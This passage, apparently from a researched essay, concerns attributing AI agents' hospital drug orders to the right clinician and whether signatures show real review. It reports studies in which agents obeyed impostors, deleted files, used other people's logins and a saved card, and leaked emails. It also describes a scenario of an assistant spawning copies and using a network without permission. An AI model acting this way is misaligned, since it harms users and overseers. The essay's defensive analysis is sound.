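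Even when sections of its input are marked by source, a model may not rely on the markers to tell who wrote them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can identify who wrote a passage: from the markers around it, or from its content and style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) notes that the two always go together in training, because text in the user section also reads like a user's question. A model can therefore learn to go by style. Both papers study confusion between kinds of source, such as users and tools, rather than between two users. Two doctors on one ward write in much the same style and have no markers of their own, so they are probably harder for a model to tell apart.

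### Where the name can drop out

The link between the nurse and the order has to survive five stages:

1. The message arrives. The messaging program records the account that sent it, which will be the resident's if the nurse is using her open session.
2. The software builds the prompt, the text it sends to the model. To save space, it may replace older messages with a summary such as "the team wants the potassium in bed 12 corrected", which names nobody.
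3. The model plans. It may list the steps, such as checking kidney function and then ordering potassium, without noting whose request each step serves.
4. The model produces a tool call with values for the patient, drug and dose. If the call has no field for the request behind it, the link ends here.
5. The software attaches a token. If it holds tokens for several people, it might use the token of whoever wrote last, or let the model name someone. Either method can pick the wrong person.

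The EHR can't detect a mistake at the last stage, because the token is genuine. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit in credentials that identify a running program. These credentials prove that a trusted program is calling, but they don't guarantee what it will do next.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

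The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who weren't their owners. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine emails that didn't concern him. Two agents running on the same model received similar requests to move a file, and only one refused.

The agents were also inconsistent in checking who was giving them instructions. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's during an existing conversation, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, the agent accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its own files.

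Shapira and colleagues blame the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever wrote most urgently, most recently or most forcefully, which on a hospital ward at night would often be the nurse.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they do. The agents also had far more freedom than a hospital should allow, including unrestricted use of their own computers. But ordinary work on a ward can cause requests to get mixed up even when nobody impersonates anyone.

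### One person asks and another amends

Suppose the resident asks the agent to order 40 milliequivalents of intravenous potassium for bed 12. Before it does, the nurse writes that the patient's kidneys are getting worse and the dose should be 20. She may well be right, but choosing a dose is a prescribing decision, even when the new dose is lower.

The resident is the requester of the order, because her instruction started it. The nurse is the requester of the change. The agent should hold the order until the resident has seen the new dose. If it simply sends the latest version with the resident's token, the chart will show her ordering a dose she never chose. The record should keep each version with its author:

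```
02:11 | order asked for by: resident | potassium, IV, 40 mEq | bed 12
02:12 | change asked for by: nurse   | 40 to 20 mEq
02:14 | change confirmed by: resident
02:14 | action: create order         | potassium, IV, 20 mEq | bed 12
```

If the order has already reached the pharmacy when the nurse writes, her message starts a separate action that needs its own entry and approval.

### Two requests become one order

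Suppose the resident and the attending both ask for potassium for bed 12 within a few minutes of each other, neither knowing about the other's request. The agent should place only one order, because two would double the dose. Both doctors are requesters, but the token names only one of them as the person represented. The record can list both messages.

Recording both doctors' names matters if one of them changes their mind. If the resident withdraws her request and the record lists only her, the agent may cancel an order that the attending still wants. With both names, it can check with the attending first.

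Merging requests from several people is riskier when the requests differ. If a nurse asks for a repeat blood test while a resident asks for potassium, the agent might send both in one call with the resident's token. The test result could then go to the resident, who never asked for it. A safer rule is to merge requests only when they are for the same thing and at least one of the people asking could have ordered it alone.

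### An instruction outlives the shift

An attending tells an agent to watch a patient's potassium, then hands over to another doctor and goes home. Hours later, at 2.10 a.m., the potassium falls. If the low result alone caused the agent to act, the attending is still the requester. If the agent acted only because a nurse messaged it, the nurse is the requester, and the attending's instruction at most authorized the action. The software can often distinguish these cases by recording whether a laboratory alert or a message started the run.

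A hospital could have standing instructions lapse at handover unless the incoming doctor adopts them. That doctor would then become the agent's principal for the task, and the record would show the original instruction, who gave it and when, and who adopted it. If nobody adopts the instruction, the agent can still report the low result but shouldn't order anything.

An agent can also apply one user's instructions to other users they were never meant for. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Attacker Needed* with an agent that answers questions about hospital records and saves past exchanges in a shared memory. In one example, a user asks for the five most frequent laboratory tests and wants microbiology cultures counted as tests for a clinical dashboard. When a later user asks for the five most frequent tests, the agent counts the cultures again, which changes the list.

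The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions like this one for two sets of hospital records and a simulated Slack workspace. They paired each with up to three related tasks, which the agent could complete correctly without the earlier exchange, and ran each pair three times. With the exchange in shared memory, the agent's output got worse in 60% and 71% of runs on the two sets of hospital records and in 57% of runs on Slack. On one set of hospital records, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so the user would usually have had no warning.

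These rates don't apply directly to a working hospital. Yang, Li and colleagues chose tasks that the conventions were likely to affect, and their agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Still, a better model may not help if the memory doesn't record who each convention was for.

In another test, a language model cleaned each exchange before it was saved. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% on Slack. On the hospital records, the rates fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the memory also held program code that still contained the conventions.

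On the ward, the attending's instruction needs to be recorded with a patient number, an author and an end time. If the agent saves it only under "bed 12", it could apply the instruction to the next patient in that bed.

### Two clinicians disagree

Suppose the attending physician tells the agent to give potassium and a kidney specialist tells it to hold off. Each doctor has requested a different action, and the agent can't do both, so it should stop and ask which instruction to follow. Whoever settles the disagreement becomes the requester of the next action. The record should include both instructions, the time the agent stopped and the name of the person who decided.

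Letting the agent decide by rank would be quicker. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with simulated coworkers whose authority the model could see, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. The model had to choose which instructions to accept, and its score fell when it wrongly accepted or refused one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9.

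Newer models weren't always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests whenever a vendor changes the model behind an agent. Models also got worse at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

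Rank is a poor guide on a ward. If the nurse writes "stop, his heart rhythm has changed", the agent should stop, whatever the attending physician said. Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe their fixed hierarchy as a test setting and don't recommend it for real use. A sensible default is to pause the order when anyone asks to stop it and page the doctor on duty immediately, because delay can also harm the patient.

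### Separate sessions and memories

Most of these mix-ups can happen only when two people's words are in the same text. A hospital can prevent that by giving each person a separate session and memory, so the agent sees only the nurse's messages when it works for the nurse.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when users' logins are not kept separate. They put 763 saved logins from a simulated set of apps with 99 users into one shared memory. When an agent looked up what it needed for a task, the memory returned someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps involved. Agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

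Agents did much worse in a harder test, in which So and colleagues replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as the user's own record and with no owner's name. All seven models used the other person's login, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. In one run of a related test, an agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and still passed the official check that the task was done. A hospital that tests only whether the right orders appear would miss this kind of error.

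Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes cut misuse of other people's logins from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins helped much less, cutting misuse by Claude Sonnet 5 from 31 to 25 of 35 runs. But a name in a note is only text, and it can be wrong. When So and colleagues put the requester's name on someone else's login, the agents used it in as many as 32 of 35 runs. They recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session and also dividing the memory by user, which was the only arrangement they found that kept other people's logins out of the prompt entirely.

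A hospital has several ways to stop an agent from leaking one user's information to another. In experiments described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), dividing the agent's memory, filtering it by owner, or checking who owns whatever it returned could each block such leaks. Relying on the model to decide who may see what is riskier. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models couldn't reliably restrict information to the users allowed to see it.

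A ward can't keep everything separate, though, since its staff look after the same patients. Shared facts belong in the patient's chart, where the EHR controls who can read them. Private messages and personal preferences can stay in the memory the agent keeps for each user.

### What separation costs

The most extreme form of separation gives each person their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with one agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. Users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. The shared agent got better results for the group in all four settings.

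The clinic is the setting closest to a hospital ward. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic during one morning. An attempt to fit a patient in succeeds only if the agent moves a routine appointment, rebooks the person who had it, and meets the urgent patient's deadline. Each patient's details arrived in one call in half of the 24 clinic scenarios, and in pieces over two to five calls in the rest. The separate agents in this table could message each other.

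| Model | One call: shared agent | One call: separate agents | Several calls: shared agent | Several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For most models, separation increased failures the most when the details arrived in pieces, as they usually do on a ward. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it led to about 36 more failures for every 100 urgent patients.

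Better instructions removed much of this disadvantage. Paliskara and colleagues told each separate agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the separate agents' success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. The shared agent doesn't seem to have had the same instructions, so this isn't a fair comparison. The improvement suggests that a hospital could make separate agents work well for a familiar task.

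In the group orders, agents often acted before reading a message they had been sent. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed it, but the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its waiting messages. With the check, Opus 5 followed the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without it. A hospital could also block any order for the patient in bed 12 while the agent has unread messages about that patient. If the nurse's change of dose arrived while the agent was preparing the resident's order, the agent would then have to read it before placing the order.

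*Worse Together* measured how well the group did, not whether each action was traced to the right person. A shared agent could book every patient correctly and still record the wrong requester each time. The study is a good reason to let one agent see all the requests about a patient, but the hospital still needs to keep each person's authority separate.

### Choosing the token outside the model

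A hospital can do both if ordinary software, and not the language model, decides whose token to use. For the nurse's message, it could work like this:

1. The messaging program checks the nurse's login and gives her message a number.
2. The agent's software opens a task under that number and stores her staff ID where the model can't change it.
3. The model reads her message and whatever else it may see about the patient, then proposes a tool call.
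4. A gateway between the agent and the EHR looks up the task, obtains a token that names the nurse and the agent, and attaches it to the call.
5. The EHR applies the nurse's rights and refuses the potassium order.
6. The gateway saves the message number, the call and the refusal together.

The model never handles tokens, so a persuasive message can't make it pick the attending's token. To use the attending's standing instruction, the software would have to open a separate task in the attending's name, and it would do that only if the instruction was still in force.

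Yang, Zhu and colleagues also favour authorisation checks outside the model, and their results support this. In a test where models had to protect confidential information, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protection but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. But the researchers warn that filtering requests may not be enough either.

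The model can still take actions that the requester didn't ask for while working on that person's task. Suppose the resident asks only for a repeat blood test. While working on that, the model reads the nurse's message and orders potassium as well, and the resident's token allows it. The gateway could refuse any drug order under a task that began as a blood test. But it would need a precise statement of what each request covers, and "Can you sort out the potassium in bed 12?" isn't precise enough. The method also depends on the nurse using her own login in the first step.

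### Asking again

When authority is unclear, the agent should ask a person. The software can detect some of these cases without the model, by checking whether the sender is allowed to order the drug, or by checking the rota to see whether the author of a standing instruction is still on duty. Detecting a conflict between two messages usually takes a language model, which may miss it.

Models can't be relied on to ask for missing information unprompted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues had models arrange meetings with people who didn't all state their availability at once. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, and weaker ones often settled on a time before asking for the missing information. For high-risk orders, it is safer to program the software to ask.

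The question also has to reach the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account, and they checked by asking that same account. A question posted in the ward's shared chat has a similar flaw, because anyone at an open session could answer it. A reply to a prompt on the duty doctor's registered phone is better evidence of who answered.

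The prompt should include the latest result, the proposed dose, the nurse's request and any standing instruction that bears on it. If the resident is on duty and approves, the authority for the order is hers and the nurse remains the requester:

```
02:11 | asked for by: nurse        | message: "sort out the potassium"
02:12 | question sent to: resident | registered phone
02:14 | approved by: resident      | potassium, IV, 20 mEq | bed 12
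02:14 | action: create order       | person: resident | agent: ward-agent
```

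## Does a signature show that someone decided?

The resident approved 20 milliequivalents of potassium two minutes after the agent's question reached her phone. If the dose proves wrong, the hospital may point to her approval and argue that the decision was hers. That argument has four premises:

1. She saw the order that went to the pharmacy.
2. She had the knowledge and information to judge it.
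3. She had time to check it and was free to refuse.
4. Anyone who approves an order under these conditions should answer for it.

A signature doesn't establish any of the first three premises. Even the two proofs of identity that US law requires for controlled drugs would only confirm who signed. The fourth premise is a claim about law and ethics, and it applies only if the other three are true.

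### Orders that staff type for doctors

A doctor may sign an order that differs from the one she asked for. In Japan, medical assistants are allowed to enter prescriptions and certain test orders for doctors after 32 hours of training and an exam. Japan introduced this qualification in 2008, partly because it is short of physicians.

*Incident reports involving hospital administrative staff* (Akiyama, Akiyama and colleagues, 2020) analyses 85 reports that administrative staff submitted to a national safety database between April 2010 and March 2019. Of the 39 incidents that directly affected patient care, 24 involved prescriptions that staff had written on a doctor's behalf. In 15 of these, the drug name, dose, unit or schedule was wrong. In the other nine, staff had copied the prescribed drugs incorrectly.

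In one case, a doctor asked a staff member to type an order for digoxin, a heart drug, and the staff member mistyped the amount. If the doctor had signed the order without checking it, her signature would have been on a dose that nobody chose. In another case, a staff member swapped a patient's height and weight in the chart, and a doctor used those figures to prescribe a cancer drug, though someone noticed the mistake in time. That doctor did make a decision, but used false information to make it.

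The 85 reports are only 0.3% of the 30,823 in the database, but that doesn't mean such errors are rare. Reporting was voluntary, hospitals forwarded only some of the reports, and the researchers left out incidents that doctors or nurses had reported. The researchers had no count of the prescriptions that staff typed correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The reports also don't show how often doctors caught a mistake before signing.

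A doctor who checks an assistant's typing can compare it with the dose she remembers asking for. If an agent chose the dose, she has no earlier decision to compare it with, so she has to work out the right dose herself or trust the agent.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

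According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 65% to 75% of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without changing a word. If those figures are the range across the four drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each one unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. An edit therefore shows that a doctor worked on the text, but not that the doctor found the error.

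This was a small simulation with invented errors, and the doctors may take more care with real patients. They were also replying to messages, which are longer than drug orders and have more places where a mistake can go unnoticed. By contrast, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

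*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) also suggests that clinicians screen out many bad drafts. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, 60% below the comparison figure of 0.69. But more of the remaining errors were subtle, such as a failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care. Such omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen.

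Careful review can work much better than it did in the simulation. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify.

Doctors using the same kind of AI tool vary widely in how they review its output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write notes and found that 41% correct nearly all of them, while 16% correct a tenth or less. Some of the second group may have better tools or simpler patients. Even so, an investigator who sees only signatures can't tell a doctor who checks everything from one who checks almost nothing.

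### Could the signer judge the order?

A doctor can read every word of a draft and still be unable to judge it. Suppose the ward agent mistakenly took its laboratory result from the patient in bed 14. The prompt on the resident's phone would show that result beside a dose that fits it, and both would look right. The AMA, the US doctors' association, has raised a similar concern that physicians may have no way to verify plausible recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

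The agent's advice can also make her judgement worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's output didn't remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A hospital that adds the agent's reasons to every draft may therefore get more signatures without getting better decisions.

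Telling doctors to stop and think is not enough either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing, which prompts clinicians to pause and question their first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a trial with medical students. It argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The resident adds little protection if she relies on the same wrong laboratory result as the agent, but more if the prompt takes her to the result in the patient's own chart.

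The signer also has to know what actions her approval will allow. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that a clinician who doesn't understand what actions an agent may take can't oversee them reliably. If the resident thinks she is approving one dose, and the agent treats her reply as permission to repeat it whenever the potassium falls, she has decided on only the first dose.

### What a thousand signatures would miss

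The third premise concerns time. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds each. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

Suppose a hospital's agents prepare 1,000 orders and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. The number of wrong orders that a doctor signs is:

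```
wrong orders signed = orders × error rate × (1 − catch rate)
```

We assume that a quick review takes 36 seconds per order and catches 30% of errors, the middle of the range in the portal simulation. We assume that a thorough review takes 4.5 minutes per order and catches 88%, the rate in the speech recognition study. A third option is to review 100 high-risk orders thoroughly and the other 900 quickly, and here we assume the same error rate in both groups.

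| Review | Wrong orders caught | Wrong orders signed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick for all | 15 | 35 | 600 minutes |
| Thorough for all | 44 | 6 | 4,500 minutes |
| Thorough for 100, quick for 900 | 18 | 32 | 990 minutes |

These figures are rough illustrations. The error rate is invented, and the others come from different tasks, none involving drug orders. A real catch rate would depend on the kind of error as well as the time available.

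With quick review, a doctor would sign 70% of the wrong orders. Thorough review of everything would stop 29 more wrong orders, but would take more than two hours of extra work for each one stopped. The mixed approach looks the most practical. It barely changes the total number of wrong orders signed, but it focuses the doctor's attention on orders where a mistake could kill. Of the five wrong high-risk orders, she would probably miss one at most, compared with three or four under quick review.

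Software can catch some errors before a doctor reviews the agent's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of clinical agents' work. A rule-based checker detected 71% of them, and a majority vote of language models acting as judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check.

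Real errors are likely to be harder to detect than planted ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an LLM judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians compiled. These judges also tend to overlook omissions, which are hard for doctors to catch too.

Suppose a checker removed 45 of the 50 wrong orders before the doctor saw them. If she caught 30% of the remaining five, three or four would still get through. If the checker had left only the kinds of error she also misses, all five would get through.

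None of this software gives the doctor more freedom to refuse. If the ward falls behind whenever she rejects a draft, or the hospital counts her rejections against her, her approval is weaker evidence that she agreed. The Post Office's subpostmasters "accepted" Horizon's figures because they couldn't keep trading otherwise.

### Who should answer for a wrong order?

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework on agentic AI that includes four questions to guide liability and licensure, Bruce reports. In a second framework, published on 29 October, the AMA called for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says the second framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance for organisations that use clinical AI.

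The second framework divides responsibility between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, physicians answer for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise", and health care organisations answer for how they select, introduce, govern and monitor the systems. The framework adds that physician oversight can't substitute for adequate evidence and system design. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's reasoning that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the system's development and deployment.

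In November the AMA went further and asked for legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital requires staff to use a particular product, the AMA wants the hospital to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

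Applied to bed 12, this would divide responsibility roughly as follows.

| Party | What it would answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | Judgement she could meaningfully exercise | She approved a high dose although the prompt clearly showed failing kidneys |
| The hospital | Choosing, setting up and monitoring the agent | It left the kidney result off the prompt, or gave her far too many drafts to check |
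| The developer | Faults in a product that staff used as intended | The agent attached another patient's laboratory result |

The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability, and its proposals are not law. Its page *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* warns physicians that they can be liable for clinical decisions informed by AI. Other medical bodies put more of the burden on the doctor. Ehrenfeld, an AMA leader, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the principles' emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

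The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A resident who signs drafts all night could easily be blamed in this way.

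A contract can help shift liability to the clinician. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Whether that is fair depends on whether the doctors could check the tool's output. Contracts can also shift the cost through indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

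Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But dividing responsibility can make it harder for an injured patient to win a case. Cohen warned in Medical Brief that the parties may blame each other and may already have contracts that reallocate liability. The patient may also struggle to get information about how the product works.

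### Tying the agent to the person with control

Arbel and colleagues open with a story about a user who gives approval without making a decision. The user's AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which call on other companies' agents. Another assistant, which runs the user's home devices, later offers to show the technical details, but the user declines. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The user had approved a faster connection but was at best vaguely aware of how the AI agents achieved it.

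Arbel and colleagues want to tie each agent to a human principal because the law has to identify who was in charge before it can hold a person liable for harm. They argue that the law must connect each action to the humans most able to control the agent, who may not be the ones closest to the action.

The resident is the person on the ward closest to the order. If the agent gets one dose wrong and she could have caught it, she may also be the person with the most control over the mistake. But if the agent makes the same mistake on forty wards, the people with the most control are those who configured it, tested it and could have switched it off. The residents' signatures on those orders would be a poor reason to blame the residents.

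Arbel and colleagues would also require every action of an AI-run company to carry a secure digital certificate that leads to the company's human owners. The certificate would make it easier to find a principal, but it wouldn't show that the principal had approved the particular order.

### Why hospitals should still name a signer

Spreading responsibility has risks too. Doctors have a legal duty to treat patients with reasonable care, but if the hospital and the vendor always paid for wrong orders, a busy doctor would have less reason to read the drafts. A company may also treat compensation as a business cost, whereas a doctor can lose her licence and has to face the patient's family. When a named person signs, the pharmacist knows whom to ring, and at least one person has a reason to refuse a bad order.

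The veterans' hospital case supports this reply, because two doctors received the biopsy result and neither acted on it. Naming several responsible parties can mean that none of them feels responsible for the patient. The AMA's June policies also call for "meaningful physician oversight" and treat AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker (Physicians Practice, 2026). It is hard to ask that doctors keep this authority and also be completely protected from its consequences.

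But a duty of care requires only reasonable care, which depends on what the doctor could have done. Making the resident liable for errors she had no way to see won't help her catch them, and it may lead her to reject good drafts or stop using the agent. The best argument for a named signer therefore also implies that the hospital must give her the right information and enough time. If the hospital wants to rely on her signature in a dispute, it should be able to show that she had both.

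### What the log would need to show

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working. For a signature to count as evidence of review, the log would need to cover the first three premises:

- **What she saw.** The log should keep the exact version of the draft, the results on the screen and their source.
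- **What she could check.** It should record which supporting results she opened, any warnings from checking software, and whether she overrode them.
- **Whether she had time and a real choice.** It should record how long the draft was open, how many others were waiting, and how often she had changed or refused drafts.

For bed 12, a fuller version of the resident's approval might look like this:

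```
02:12:05 | shown to: resident    | draft 2: potassium, IV, 20 mEq
         | on screen: potassium result 02:10, kidney result 01:30
02:12:40 | opened: kidney result | source: chart for bed 12
02:14:10 | signed: resident      | fingerprint | no changes
         | drafts waiting: 3     | refused tonight: 2 of 11
```

This is much better evidence than a name and a time, but it doesn't prove that she thought about the dose. Such a log is better at ruling out review than at confirming it. If she had signed 40 drafts in a minute, nobody could claim she had checked them. If a draft was open for two minutes, she may have studied it or been talking to a nurse. The portal simulation shows that edits are ambiguous too.

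A hospital can get stronger evidence by planting wrong drafts among ordinary ones, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many the doctors catch. The software would have to block every planted draft from reaching the pharmacy, so a training copy of the EHR would be the safest place to start. The test would measure how often the ward's review process catches wrong drafts, which signatures can't show.

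A hospital could also have doctors check a sample of finished work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) for omissions, inventions and other errors. The vendor separately reported how much of the text physicians had edited.

Many organisations would find it hard to produce even a simpler record. Balonis reports a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in which half said they couldn't assemble a complete audit record of AI access to data within one business day. Balonis works for Kiteworks, which ran the survey, and the respondents assessed themselves.

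The main objection to this monitoring is that it would burden clinicians who already have too little time. AI drafts don't reliably save them time. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-portal messages in which the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Adding a five-second confirmation to each of the 1,000 orders in the example would take another 83 minutes.

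Monitoring can also do harm even when it takes no extra time. A doctor who knows the system measures how long each draft stays open can leave a draft open while she does something else. Managers might use the figures to rank staff, and lawyers might use a nine-second review against a doctor who had 150 drafts to sign. Doctors would then have good reason to distrust the log, even though it could also clear them of blame.

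The hospital can avoid most of the extra work by having software record what was on the screen and when, without asking the doctor to click anything. It can limit the most detailed records to high-risk orders such as intravenous potassium. The fear of surveillance is harder to address. Giving doctors access to their own records would help, as would using individual timings only when investigating a particular order. The log should also record the workload the hospital gave the signer, so that an investigator who finds a nine-second review can see how many other drafts were waiting.
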